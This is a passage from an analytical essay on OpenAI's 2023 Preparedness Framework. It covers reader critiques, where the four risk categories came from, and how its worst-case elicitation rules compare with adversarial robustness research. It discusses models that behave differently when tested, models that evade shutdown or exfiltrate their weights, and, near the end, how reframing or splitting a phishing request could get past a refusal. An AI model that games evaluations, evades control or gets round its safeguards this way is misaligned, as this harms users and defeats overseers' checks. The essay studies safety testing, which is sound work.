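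Stein-Perlman welcomed the board's new power as a rare commitment, since AI companies seldom gave their boards any specific power besides removing the chief executive. Mowshowitz made a similar point, with the events of November in mind, but thought a risky release should need the agreement of the Preparedness team, the advisory group, leadership and the board. The framework instead used the same process for a decision to go ahead as for a decision to stop. Mowshowitz compared this arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but could not prevent.

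Akash (2024), a LessWrong contributor, supported a narrower version in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, suggesting a veto for the chair of the advisory group and the head of Preparedness. One reader doubted that this would help, because leadership might choose a less independent or less cautious person for a job that could block a release, and a person who can spot problems but has to argue about them may be more useful than one who has a veto and spots nothing. The objection has some force at OpenAI, where leadership chose the chair. It is weaker against a veto for the board, whose members the chief executive did not formally appoint.

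Gizmodo's *OpenAI's new board members are now the boss of Sam Altman* was sceptical that the board would use its power. The directors were Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. Gizmodo described the new members as "big fans of Altman" with backgrounds in politics and business, whereas the old board had included outspoken advocates of AI safety. The description doesn't fit D'Angelo very well, since he had sat on the board that dismissed Altman.

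Independent auditors would either reproduce the scorecard results or review the methods, as often as the advisory group specified or when leadership or the board asked. SaferAI wanted outsiders on the advisory group itself. OpenAI would also hold a safety drill at least once a year, to practise for emergencies and to see how its staff behaved under commercial pressure. Akash wanted a drill every month. OpenAI would let the board see reports and decisions, and let its staff see them with some redactions, but it did not promise to publish them.

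In December 2023 the team responsible for all this testing had four members, including Mądry, who told Axios he expected it to grow to between 15 and 20.

### A worked example: "high" risk in persuasion

OpenAI included a hypothetical example to show how the framework's parts fit together. The Preparedness team tests a newly trained model and finds that its pre-mitigation risk in persuasion is high. The team includes this finding and the evidence for it in its monthly report.

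The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the finding, and two of the baselines take effect. OpenAI must not release the model until safety measures bring the risk down to medium, and it must protect the model from anyone likely to steal it, which probably includes foreign disinformation groups. The development rule doesn't apply, because the framework allows further work on a model at high risk.

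The Preparedness team then consults other teams and draws up a plan of safety measures. The advisory group agrees with the plan, and its chair sends it to leadership for a decision, with copies of everything to the board. Leadership approves the plan, and the board does not overrule the decision.

While development continues, the team keeps testing the model with and without the safety measures. Its risk level remains high without them but is medium with them. An outside audit confirms this, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", and OpenAI approves the release.

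Everyone in the story agrees, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the advisory group recommended against a release that the chief executive wanted. The same is true of the document's other example, in which the team finds a much better way of prompting its models. This leads to a forecast that a model still in training will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. Under the fast-track procedure, OpenAI stops developing the model until it has measures that will keep the risk at high or below. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, and the board does not intervene.

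The persuasion example also leaves out what the safety measures are. Only two of OpenAI's sample tests for the category show safety measures lowering the model's score, and both are about politics. One tests whether a long conversation with a digital "friend" changes people's views more than a long conversation with a real person. Mowshowitz pointed out that a model trained to refuse political requests would appear safe on such a test while remaining just as persuasive about everything else. He suggested also testing models on harmless goals. A model that can persuade people to keep a gratitude journal can probably persuade them to buy a particular product.

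### What the first readers thought

Stein-Perlman wrote on the day of publication that it was "a good day for AI safety", and approved of testing models for dangerous abilities, deciding beforehand how to respond to the results, and making the commitment in public. A day later, Stein-Perlman mostly took back the praise. The structure still seemed good to Stein-Perlman, but the high and critical thresholds looked far too high. Stein-Perlman thought a system could very plausibly "kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category", which would be a fatal flaw in such a framework.

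Stein-Perlman asked for counterarguments, and one reader offered a rationale. In the categories other than autonomy, "high" seemed to mean the ability of a skilled professional, and "critical" something superhuman. The reader reasoned that the world has survived even though many skilled people could already do harm. But the reader thought this reasoning did not hold for persuasion, because people as persuasive as Nelson Mandela or Barack Obama are very rare and do not work for a few cents.

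That exception is hard to confine to persuasion. OpenAI explained its cybersecurity scale by saying that skilled attackers are scarce, and that a model that matches them would end the scarcity because its owner can run many copies at once. That the world has survived with a limited number of experts is weak evidence that it would survive with an almost unlimited supply.

Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict three days after publication, though in a more positive tone. The framework had exceeded expectations, but it was vague in several places and its critical thresholds were too high. Mowshowitz also found some of the gaps between levels odd. In CBRN, the high level involves people with basic training and the critical level involves anyone, but Mowshowitz thought a few billion people could complete an introductory biology course in six months with GPT-4's help. In cybersecurity, a model could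 enable large numbers of people with ordinary skill to carry out serious attacks they couldn't carry out before, and still not reach the high level if they had to keep helping it.

Mowshowitz objected mainly to the development rule, because a company that stops when its model reaches critical already has a critical model, which might be stolen or be dangerous during training. The provision for forecasts partly meets this objection, since OpenAI was supposed to act before a model reached critical. But the rule still let training continue if safety measures would bring the risk back to high. Mowshowitz argued that such measures should not count at the critical level, because nobody knew whether the training process itself was safe.

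Akash found the document clearer and more concrete than Anthropic's policy, but thought the "high" risk level for autonomy was too permissive. OpenAI could use a model rated "high" internally, and a model that could do original machine learning work might speed up AI research enough to start a runaway cycle of self-improvement.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic problem in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post. He argued that if "mitigation" meant training a model against the tests until it passed them, the plan would probably do more harm than having no safety plan at all, because the tests would no longer detect the problem while it remained. SaferAI had the same concern, and added that the procedure could favour models that behave differently in tests than in use.

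Another reader answered that some tests are hard to cheat. If skilled attackers cannot make a model do harm, its safety measures are probably adequate, even if they look improvised. The reader added that removing dangerous biology from the training data would be a more fundamental fix than teaching a model to refuse. The point about attackers has some merit, but researchers on adversarial robustness had for years seen defences withstand early attacks and then fail against later ones. The framework gives no example of a mitigation OpenAI would reject, though one could have narrowed the disagreement.

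SaferAI also asked that the levels measure risk instead of what a model can do. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power measure risk by estimating how likely an accident is and how much damage it would cause. To do the same, OpenAI would have to work through scenarios. In SaferAI's example, an employee leaks a model and a terrorist uses it to create a disease that kills 1% of the population. Experts would estimate the probability of each scenario, even if only to within a factor of ten, and OpenAI could set its thresholds by the total risk. The first estimates would be very rough, but without some such estimates, Stein-Perlman and OpenAI had no common scale for arguing about whether a threshold was too high.

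A biologist writing as Gunn dismissed the proposed CBRN tests as nonsense that seemed to have had no input from scientists. Mowshowitz thought this too harsh, since OpenAI had offered the tests as illustrations and did not intend anyone to run them as written. Tejal Patwardhan of the Preparedness team celebrated online that OpenAI would "ship so hard on safety". Mowshowitz would not go that far, but called the framework a large move in the right direction.

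Readers outside the AI safety community had different objections. DeepLearning.AI called the framework a step forward but complained that it concentrated on unlikely, long-term outcomes and ignored social bias and factual errors, which were already affecting people. OpenAI had assigned those problems to another team, so the complaint is about its priorities. In a CNN report, *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*, Thorbecke mentioned critics who thought companies should not regulate themselves and lawmakers needed to do more. Mądry did not present the framework as a substitute for regulation. He told Axios that he hoped every AI company would "do some form of this", and that it could also be a model for regulators.

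## Where did the four risk categories come from?

OpenAI had already looked for all four dangers in GPT-4 before Mądry joined the company. The safety report released with the model in March 2023, two months before he arrived, covers cyberattacks, weapons, influence operations and self-replication. This suggests that the Preparedness team inherited its list from people who were already testing AI models and writing policies about them. Alternatively, a researcher used to thinking about adversaries might have asked what a malicious person would do with a powerful model and arrived at the same four categories. Both explanations could be partly true. The way OpenAI defined and graded each category is better evidence of an adversary-centred habit than the choice of categories.

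### Twelve risks, then four

The safety report is a "system card" that OpenAI appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model, eventually using more than fifty in fields that included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity and disinformation. The card lists twelve risks that OpenAI explored, including weapons proliferation, cybersecurity, and disinformation and influence operations. It covers self-replication under "risky emergent behaviors". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably couldn't yet.

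The rest of the list includes hallucinations, social bias, privacy, economic impacts and overreliance. None of these was on the list that OpenAI gave the Preparedness team in October 2023. The most likely reason is scale, since the team was responsible for catastrophic risks. If OpenAI had chosen risks by whether they involved malicious users, its list would have been somewhat different. OpenAI found that GPT-4 could help someone with outside data try to identify private individuals, and that an early version would write hate speech for people who set out to get it, but neither risk became one of the four categories.

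OpenAI conceded in the system card that its recruiting probably favoured risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The resulting list was fairly conventional, so a later team could easily have arrived at much of it without any special method.

### What other organisations listed

In May 2023, the month Mądry joined OpenAI, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes. Jade Leung, one of the two at OpenAI, had helped organise a workshop on dangerous-capability testing that February.

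Eight of the nine capabilities fit fairly well into OpenAI's later categories. Cyber-offence and weapons acquisition match directly. OpenAI put deception under persuasion, and political strategy arguably belongs there too. Self-proliferation, AI development and long-horizon planning all appear in some form in the autonomy levels. Only situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it, has no obvious category.

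In July, OpenAI and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), the pledge on red teaming covered misuse, harm to society, and dangers to national security, including biology and cybersecurity. Several companies also agreed to test for self-replication, according to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then called ARC Evals, was the part of ARC that had tested GPT-4.

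ARC Evals published that page in September to explain what a responsible scaling policy should contain. It works through two examples of dangerous abilities, helping to make bioweapons and "autonomous replication and adaptation". A week earlier, Anthropic (2023) had released its own policy, which covers misuse (for example, CBRN and cyber threats) and autonomy. Anthropic left misinformation, bias and toxicity to its other safety work.

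OpenAI announced the Preparedness team and its planned "Risk-Informed Development Policy" in October. The table shows where each category had appeared by then.

| 2023 | Document | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | System card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Yes | Yes, as weapons proliferation | Yes, as disinformation and influence operations | Yes, as self-replication |
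| May | Paper by Shevlane and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as weapons acquisition | Yes, with deception and political strategy listed separately | Yes, as self-proliferation, with AI development listed separately |
| July | White House commitments | Yes | Biology named | Not named in the red-teaming pledge | Yes, as self-replication |
| 19 September | Policy by Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Misinformation left to other work | Yes |
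| 26 September | Proposal by ARC Evals, now METR | Only as a use for self-copying models | Bioweapons | Only as a use for self-copying models | Yes |
| October | Team announcement by OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "individualized persuasion" | Yes, as autonomous replication and adaptation |

The documents share wording as well as subjects. OpenAI's October list repeats ARC Evals' phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" and its abbreviation, ARA. Shevlane and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI all used "hundreds of billions of dollars" of damage to define the scale of harm that concerned them. Anthropic measured the danger of misuse against what people could already learn from search engines and textbooks, and three months later OpenAI used the same comparison to define low CBRN risk. Shevlane and colleagues imagined a model that earns money from online piecework and spends it on cloud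 computing. OpenAI's examples of medium-risk autonomy include completing a task on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, and renting a server.

So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, because these organisations were reading one another's work and some were writing together. ARC's people are especially prominent. They tested GPT-4, advised Anthropic on its policy, and proposed the general scheme for such policies, and ARC's Paul Christiano co-wrote the May paper.

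OpenAI acknowledged some of this. In the 2023 framework, the sentence thanking other organisations links the words "Responsible Scaling Policies" to ARC Evals' page. OpenAI also described the framework as one way of meeting its White House commitments. In its October update for the UK summit, OpenAI said that lessons from an internal review would inform the framework's design as well. Its joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft had reviewed GPT-4 before release, with a strong emphasis on adversarial testing. None of these statements is specifically about the categories, but they describe the only documented influences on the framework, all of which come from outside Mądry's academic field.

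OpenAI did claim one difference from the other policies, saying it chose a new name because models could improve dramatically without an increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. The difference is small, because both ARC Evals and Anthropic had defined "scaling" broadly enough to include such improvements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes the framework as structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline, with new terminology.

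### Persuasion, the least settled category

Persuasion is harder to trace to earlier work than the other three categories. Neither ARC Evals nor Anthropic had made it a separate category, so OpenAI didn't copy it from the policies it acknowledged. When OpenAI told the UK summit which "frontier risks" outside testers had looked for in GPT-4, it listed CBRN, cyber risk, tool use and self-replication. Persuasion appeared only in tests of social engineering, where GPT-4 could draft realistic messages if it had the right background about the target.

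The persuasion category still had precedents in the system card and the May paper. Google DeepMind was already testing for manipulation with a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. OpenAI's October update also mentions deception and manipulation among the dangerous capabilities that a group of leading AI companies wanted to be able to report to one another confidentially. So OpenAI could have taken the idea from existing work, but it is unclear why it made persuasion one of only four categories. It moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, though its later *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk.

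The labels were still changing in the autumn of 2023. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" had become "model autonomy" by 6 December, when Mądry addressed the Senate forum, and "individualized persuasion" became "persuasion" in the published framework. The renamed autonomy category explicitly included AI research. Mądry's team was drafting the details in those weeks, so this is one of the likelier places to find its influence. But the addition concerns models improving themselves, which moves the category further from a concern with malicious people.

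### "Bad people doing bad things with AI"

The best evidence for adversary-centred thinking is Mądry's own description of the job. In his December talk, he placed OpenAI's three safety teams on a spectrum. Safety Systems, at one end, tried to stop bad people from exploiting OpenAI's products. Superalignment, at the other, worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness, in the middle, dealt with "bad people doing bad things with AI" and was to track how that danger changed over time.

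The descriptions of both Safety Systems and Preparedness mention bad people, and Mądry did not distinguish the two teams very clearly. They seem to differ mainly in time and scale. OpenAI said Safety Systems worked to make its best models safe to deploy, while Preparedness would forecast what later models might let people do. When it announced Preparedness, OpenAI also asked how malicious actors might use its models if they stole the weights, a question any security researcher might ask.

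Mądry's description clearly involves an adversary, but he introduced it by asking, "So what is left?" Superalignment was already working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and Safety Systems was responsible for current products. That left future misuse as the obvious gap, and OpenAI might have given it to a new team whoever was in charge. On Mądry's account, the division of work among OpenAI's teams explains the new team's focus at least as well as his training does.

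His description also doesn't fit the categories perfectly. OpenAI's framework covers the risk of a model escaping from its developers, which would have been Superalignment's responsibility if Preparedness had dealt only with bad people.

### Who is the adversary in each category?

Of the four categories, CBRN comes closest to a scale of attacker skill. The risk level rises as the skill an attacker needs falls, from an expert at medium to someone with basic training at high and anyone at critical. OpenAI's sample tests likewise use people with different levels of training as stand-ins for attackers. One group has training beyond a doctorate, and another consists of undergraduates with some biology coursework.

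OpenAI's CBRN scale resembles robustness research in measuring how little an attacker needs. A researcher can measure how fragile an image classifier is by looking for the smallest alteration that fools it, and OpenAI proposed to measure how dangerous a model is partly by looking for the least skilled person it would enable. OpenAI also graded models by how new and dangerous a threat they could help create, and by whether they could do the engineering or synthesis themselves.

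Grading by skill also has a more immediate source. In September, METR pointed out that someone with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon. It worried that future models would make that expertise widely available by guiding would-be terrorists through laboratory protocols in detail, and it cited work by biosecurity researchers in support. Terrorism and weapons experts have their own good reasons to care who can build which weapons, and an AI company that consulted them would probably end up with a scale like OpenAI's.

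OpenAI opened the autonomy section by saying that autonomy "enables actors to run scaled misuse" that adapts to its surroundings and evades attempts to shut it down. ARC Evals had made the same connection in September, in a scenario where rogue states or terrorists release computer worms that could grow to millions of copies. But OpenAI's four autonomy levels don't mention malicious actors. They depend only on what the model can do, and at the critical level the model itself evades control. One could treat the model as the adversary, as some security planners do, but that is the traditional concern of alignment researchers and had been familiar at OpenAI for years.

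OpenAI graded the persuasion category by the effect on the audience, regardless of who is persuading them or why. The explanation for the medium level mentions scams, but also get-out-the-vote campaigns, whose organisers are not attackers. OpenAI's argument is mainly that a model could produce, at almost no cost, persuasive material that takes skilled people a lot of effort.

Cybersecurity falls in between. OpenAI defined the levels by tasks, such as finding flaws and moving through a network, and used examples of attackers to explain why the tasks matter. These included Russian disinformation groups that buy their tools and lone actors who could attack military systems. It is hard to discuss cybersecurity without mentioning attackers, so we can infer little from these examples about who wrote the section.

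Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI preparedness framework* that the document was "focused on misuse (like Anthropic's RSP)". Anthropic set out to identify which actors might try which attacks, with what goals, methods and targets, and how likely and serious those attacks would be. This is nearly a textbook threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do). Anthropic also named the group it expected to benefit first, non-state attackers. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent and does not contain the term "threat model". OpenAI (2025) did use the term when it described the framework for a summit in Paris, after Mądry had left the team. It said that it assessed the categories through threat modelling, specialised ways of drawing out a model's abilities, outside experts, and red teaming to find worst cases.

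Robustness researchers are supposed to bring the habit of naming the adversary, but Anthropic, where Mądry did not work, does this more explicitly in its policy than OpenAI does. Either company could have learned the habit from computer security or national security.

### OpenAI's stated reasons

In the framework, OpenAI gave three reasons for grouping and naming the risks as it did:

1. Further training or specially written prompts may bring out more of a model's ability in one field than in others. OpenAI would therefore test specially enhanced models against the "worst case" it knew of in each field, and would act when any single category got worse.
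2. Separate categories would let specialists in each field design the tests and monitoring.
3. They would also allow safety measures aimed at one field, so that OpenAI would have less need for broad and disruptive restrictions.

Only the first of these reasons sounds like robustness research. All of them support having separate categories, but they would support six or ten categories just as well, and they don't explain why OpenAI chose cybersecurity and persuasion over, say, economic disruption. OpenAI added that it had grouped some risks for "operational efficiencies" and because it wanted a fairly short list, which probably explains much of the final selection.

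The Preparedness Framework's description of the categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" comes closer to explaining how they were chosen. Taken literally, it means imagining various disasters, working out which abilities a model would need in each, and keeping the shortest list that includes at least one ability from every disaster. Suppose the disasters are an attack on a power grid, an engineered plague, and a model that escapes and pays for its own servers. Cybersecurity, CBRN and autonomy cover all three. If the disasters also include the fall of a government after a tailored propaganda campaign, the list needs persuasion too.

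Robustness researchers would recognise the reasoning, because a claim of robustness also covers every attack in a defined set and none outside it. Safety engineers in other industries similarly reason from accidents back to causes. OpenAI did not publish its scenarios, so outsiders can't check whether the four categories cover all of them or whether three would have been enough. OpenAI may also have started with a familiar list and later described it as a set of tripwires.

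### Unknown unknowns

Robustness researchers usually decide what the attacker may do before they start testing. With the "unknown unknowns" workstream, OpenAI assumed it had already missed something. The Preparedness team was to follow new research, watch for misuse, and argue for any new category, for which OpenAI would then have to define risk levels.

In his December talk, Mądry included this under "paranoia", his term for always looking for what the team had missed. He wanted the search to run constantly in the background and to learn from others' findings. When an audience member worried that the Safety Advisory Group would consist only of OpenAI staff, Mądry said he disliked groupthink, which he expected from any small group of people with similar experiences, however brilliant.

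The workstream can be read as a correction of the robustness field's habit of fixing a threat model in advance. Mądry had seen what a fixed threat model leaves out. Gilmer and colleagues broke his hardened digit classifier by letting the attacker alter the background. By the field's rules, this did not refute his claim, because the attack was outside the stated limits. Such a rule is little help to a company worried about catastrophes. If someone uses its model to cause a fifth kind of disaster, the model's medium rating in the other four categories hardly matters. That experience might well lead someone to insist on a standing search for risks the threat model omits.

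Researchers who design adaptive attacks have learned that a defence can survive every known attack and still be weak, so they assume that a cleverer attacker will come along. Mądry may also have been applying this suspicion to the list of risks when he warned about checking only what comes naturally. In 2023 his team invited the public to suggest catastrophic misuses, much as he and his colleagues had invited the public to attack their networks in 2017.

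The correction reading fits the framework better. In 2017 the attackers worked within fixed limits and tried to lower a score. Entrants to OpenAI's challenge chose which harms to propose, and OpenAI judged their proposals partly on uniqueness. The workstream was meant to produce new categories, which no attack within fixed limits can do. Mądry preferred to find surprises by releasing models carefully and watching what people do with them, which also has no real counterpart in a robustness test. The extension reading better explains his tone, particularly the word "paranoia".

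Both readings assume the idea came from robustness research, but it had other possible sources. In May, Shevlane and colleagues had listed "unknown threat models" among the limits of testing, because nobody can anticipate every path to an extreme risk. Anthropic admitted in September that its tests were not comprehensive and said it had focused on the dangers it thought likely to arise first. Before Mądry joined, OpenAI was already committed to learning from gradual release. OpenAI added an assigned team and a row on the scorecard in the framework.

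The challenge was a weak test of whether the four categories left much out. Some winning ideas were fairly far from the list, such as causing plane crashes by interfering with radio frequencies. Others, including ransomware, clearly fell within cybersecurity. Most entrants emphasised persuasion, such as online radicalisation and political influence, but many had presumably just read OpenAI's list of categories, which was on the same page as the challenge announcement and had "individualized persuasion" at the top.

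### Inheritance or adversarial thinking?

Inheritance from earlier sources is much the better explanation for the subjects of the four categories. The documents show that all four were in circulation before Mądry joined OpenAI, that OpenAI staff had helped to circulate them, and that OpenAI later acknowledged the policies of other organisations. The claim that the Preparedness team took its list from these sources is an inference, but the shared wording strongly supports it.

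The argument that robustness research influenced the framework rests on similarities between the two. It is most plausible for the unknown unknowns workstream, where Mądry's public remarks closely match a lesson his field had struggled to learn. It is weaker for the CBRN scale, which biosecurity explains just as well, and has almost no evidence behind it for persuasion and autonomy. No statement by Mądry or OpenAI credits the field with any of the four categories, and the list would probably have been much the same if the head of Preparedness had never studied adversarial examples.

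## Do the scorecard and its testing rules follow robustness practice?

The testing rules, where Mądry's influence is most likely, resemble robustness research in one important way, because OpenAI promised to grade each model by the worst result its testers could get. The rules resemble it much less in how they treat the attacker, the safety measures and the publication of results. Most of the shared features had also appeared elsewhere before OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023.

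OpenAI wanted its estimate of pre-mitigation risk to account for the "worst known case" model in each risk area. Testers would use base models with strong, tailored prompts and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". Fine-tuning means further training a trained model on selected examples. For instance, a team measuring cybersecurity risk would train the model to hack well and leave out the training that teaches it to refuse. The team would then test a version with safety measures in place, again looking for the worst known case.

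In a robustness test, the attacker tries to make a model fail at something useful, such as reading a road sign, whereas OpenAI's testers would try to get a model to do something harmful. Researchers call this capability elicitation: drawing out the most a model can do by prompting, tools or further training. Both kinds of test search for an extreme, so much of the same logic applies. They are most alike when the model has its safety measures in place, because the testers are then trying to get past a defence that somebody else built.

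### An attacker with no stated budget

The 2019 guidelines that Mądry co-wrote recommend specifying an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. OpenAI's phrase "misuse vector" covers the goal, but readers have to infer the capabilities. Someone who can fine-tune a model without safeguards has roughly what a thief would have after stealing the weights, which fits OpenAI's use of the pre-mitigation score to decide how well to guard a model. However, OpenAI did not describe this thief or specify the thief's money, time, data and computing power.

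The omission matters more for fine-tuning than for prompting. A tester with unlimited data and computing power could teach a model skills it never had, so every model would eventually fail the test, just as every defence can be defeated by an attacker with no limits. Any useful grade therefore assumes some limit, even if unwritten, and two teams that assume different limits could grade the same model differently.

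Within the limit, the search should be as thorough as possible. Carlini and colleagues say that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000. They recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the search was too short. OpenAI could similarly have doubled its testers' fine-tuning effort and checked whether the score rose. The 2023 framework has no rule about when testers may stop, and nobody else had a very good one either. Three months later, METR (2024) published guidance asking testers to use the best available tools and ideally "as much elicitation as possible", and described its own recommendations as reasoned guesses.

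ARC, the non-profit that tested GPT-4 for self-replication, had been more specific about resources. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report from March 2023, ARC asked what a program built on GPT-4 could do if it started with a cloud server, a little money and an account for using a language model. This is not quite a human attacker's budget, because ARC was interested in a model acting by itself. By contrast, OpenAI's sample autonomy tests give the model "extensive scaffolding" or "some scaffolding", meaning software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps, without specifying how much.

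Later work stated its assumptions more explicitly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an OpenAI model for misuse in biology and cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed whether their method could show if the model would reach the high level "under certain threat models".

### The highest score counts

OpenAI stated its worst-case rule in words, but it is easy to write as a formula. Let $K_c$ be the set of elicitation methods that the testers know for category $c$, and let $q_c(m)$ be the model's score in that category with method $m$. The measured risk is

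$$r_c = \max_{m\in K_c} q_c(m)$$

The safety baselines also depend on the highest-risk category, since OpenAI's commitments apply when "any of the tracked risk categories increase in severity".

In an invented example, a model attempts 100 hacking tasks, and 50 successes would put it at high risk. It completes 20 tasks with a plain prompt, 35 with a carefully written prompt and 60 after fine-tuning. Averaging the results would give about 38 and keep the model below the threshold, but the worst-case rule uses the highest score, 60, which puts it at high risk. The highest score is the better guide to misuse, because an attacker who knows about fine-tuning has no reason to use the plain prompt.

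Now suppose there is a fourth method that nobody at OpenAI has thought of, and that with it the model would complete 80 tasks. The team still reports 60. The model fails anyway, so the mistake may do little harm. If the team had overlooked fine-tuning as well, it would have reported 35 and passed a model that can complete 80 tasks in the right hands. With $A_c$ as the set of all the methods available to an attacker, including those the testers don't know,

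$$\max_{m\in K_c} q_c(m) \;\le\; \max_{m\in A_c} q_c(m)$$

Adding a method can raise the maximum but can't lower it. Testers therefore measure a lower bound on what the model can do, and the error favours the developer by making the model look safer than it is. A weak attack on an image classifier likewise makes the defence look stronger than it is. The error is a particular problem for a responsible scaling policy, because METR expects such a policy to state when continuing would be too dangerous, and a developer with low scores won't notice that it has reached that point.

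The inequality assumes exact scores, but real tests are noisy. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so a team could also overestimate a model. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues described a related problem in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, the ARC Evals report from the summer of 2023. They had improved their software using some of the same tasks they later tested on, which might have inflated the results. They wrote that testers would ideally develop their methods on one set of tasks and measure the model on another. OpenAI's rule needs the same precaution because its testers could otherwise mistake a lucky run for a dangerous ability.

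OpenAI's wording mostly distinguishes what is known from what is possible. The phrase "worst known case" allows for a worse one. But elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says it intends to test for "any possible worst-case scenarios", which nobody can do. In its hypothetical emergency, a new prompting technique enlarges $K_c$, and OpenAI revises its forecast accordingly. Robustness researchers treat old scores the same way. If a team reports 99% accuracy for its defence and a later attack reduces it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want everyone to cite 80% from then on, because "the original result is wrong".

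Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI should also have adjusted its thresholds. He argued that no small team, however skilled, can get as much out of a model as the whole internet will after its release, so the thresholds should allow for what the team missed. He was mostly content for OpenAI to release a model that is exactly at medium risk, but not one that has merely failed to reach high risk in OpenAI's own tests. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue more generally that anyone who relies on such tests assumes that the testers drew out enough of the model's ability and considered all the important threats. Developers often can't justify these assumptions yet, so Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend them. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests could miss something when it wrote of the "worst known case", but it did not explain how much they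 might miss or what it would do about it.

### What does the maximum run over?

A tester who accepts the worst-case rule can still apply it in two ways. In another invented example, a model attempts ten tasks. It completes tasks 1 to 5 with one prompt and tasks 5 to 8 with another. The model completes five tasks with the better prompt, but an attacker who can change prompts between tasks can get it to complete eight. If the threshold is six, the model falls below it by the first count and above it by the second.

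Carlini and colleagues insist on the stricter count, in which the tester finds the strongest attack for each image before averaging over the images. They add that in practice the single strongest attack, used on every image, often gives nearly the same figure. OpenAI did not say which count it meant. The stricter one seems more realistic for misuse, since a hacker can use a different prompt for each stage of a break-in.

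Many of OpenAI's sample tests measure the average difference in performance between people who have a model and people who don't. All three CBRN tests and two of the four cybersecurity tests do this. In one of the cybersecurity tests, participants enter a hacking competition with or without a version of ChatGPT that can run commands on a computer.

Averages can hide the cases that matter. Suppose 40 students use only a search engine to write instructions for making a dangerous agent, and another 40 also use a model. If the model makes two students competent who would otherwise have failed, and does nothing for the other 38, the success rate rises by five percentage points. A study of that size could easily miss the change, even though two competent attackers might be enough for a catastrophe.

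Testers still have a good reason to use averages. If they looked only at the most successful person who had the model, they couldn't tell whether it had helped, because that person might have succeeded without it. The same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without the model, so researchers compare groups. Attackers of image classifiers don't have this problem, because they can run the same network on both the original image and the altered one.

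Averaging over people also has some precedent in Mądry's field, where the standard objective finds the worst alteration of each image and then averages over the images. The equivalent of finding the worst alteration would be to teach every participant the best known way of using the model for the task, but the sample tests do not mention such training. OpenAI's earlier comparison of GPT-4 with search engines was less systematic. Red teamers chose a set of questions and tried them on both, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours. A controlled experiment with two groups is better science than that comparison, though it is no more adversarial.

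Other sample tests do count a single success. The model must never convince an employee to copy its weights or run code with a hidden flaw, and it must never get through an important layer of the defences around its weights. These tests are much closer to a worst-case standard, provided the testers try often enough. If a model succeeds 3% of the time, it will still fail every attempt in about one in twenty tests of 100 attempts, because $0.97^{100}\approx 0.05$. An attacker who then made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. OpenAI didn't say how many attempts any of these tests should involve.

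### Testing with and without safety measures

Robustness researchers also test models both with and without their defences. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone who has built a defence to remove it and attack the undefended model. If that model also withstands the attack, the attack is probably faulty, and its failure against the defended model does not show that the defence works.

OpenAI had other uses for the pre-mitigation score, but comparing it with the post-mitigation score could also help check the tests. In the sample scorecard, the hypothetical model rates medium in persuasion before mitigation and low after, so the testers found an ability and the safety measures apparently suppressed it. In cybersecurity it rates low both times, so OpenAI could learn nothing from those scores about how well the safety measures work.

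The comparison is fair only if the two versions differ only in their safety measures. OpenAI's system card compared an early version of GPT-4, which had minimal safety measures, with the launch version, which had been trained further to be more helpful and less harmful. When Kinniment and colleagues gave both versions the same software and twelve tasks related to self-replication, the launch version completed three more tasks than the early one. They suggest that fine-tuning may have increased a dangerous ability that nobody had set out to train.

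OpenAI expected mitigation to lower risk, which is generally reasonable, but treating the early GPT-4 as the worst case for self-replication would have meant choosing the weaker model. Fine-tuning a model for the specific misuse makes this mistake less likely, and on this point the 2023 framework clearly improves on the system card's comparison.

The framework is less clear about whether testers would have to design new attacks against the safety measures. OpenAI wrote that it would "run the same evaluations" on the versions with and without those measures, which sounds like a rerun. But it also wanted the worst known case for the protected version, and the sample scorecard calls for the best known elicitation techniques in both columns.

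The two statements are compatible if an "evaluation" means the task but not how testers attempt it. In one of the sample tests, the task is to write a phishing email that gets employees to give up their passwords. If OpenAI trains the model to refuse, testers who repeat their original request will get a refusal and record a score of zero. Testers who say they need an example for a staff training course, or who ask for the email one harmless-looking sentence at a time, might still get it. Both groups have run the same evaluation, but only the second has tested whether the safety measure withstands attempts to get around it.

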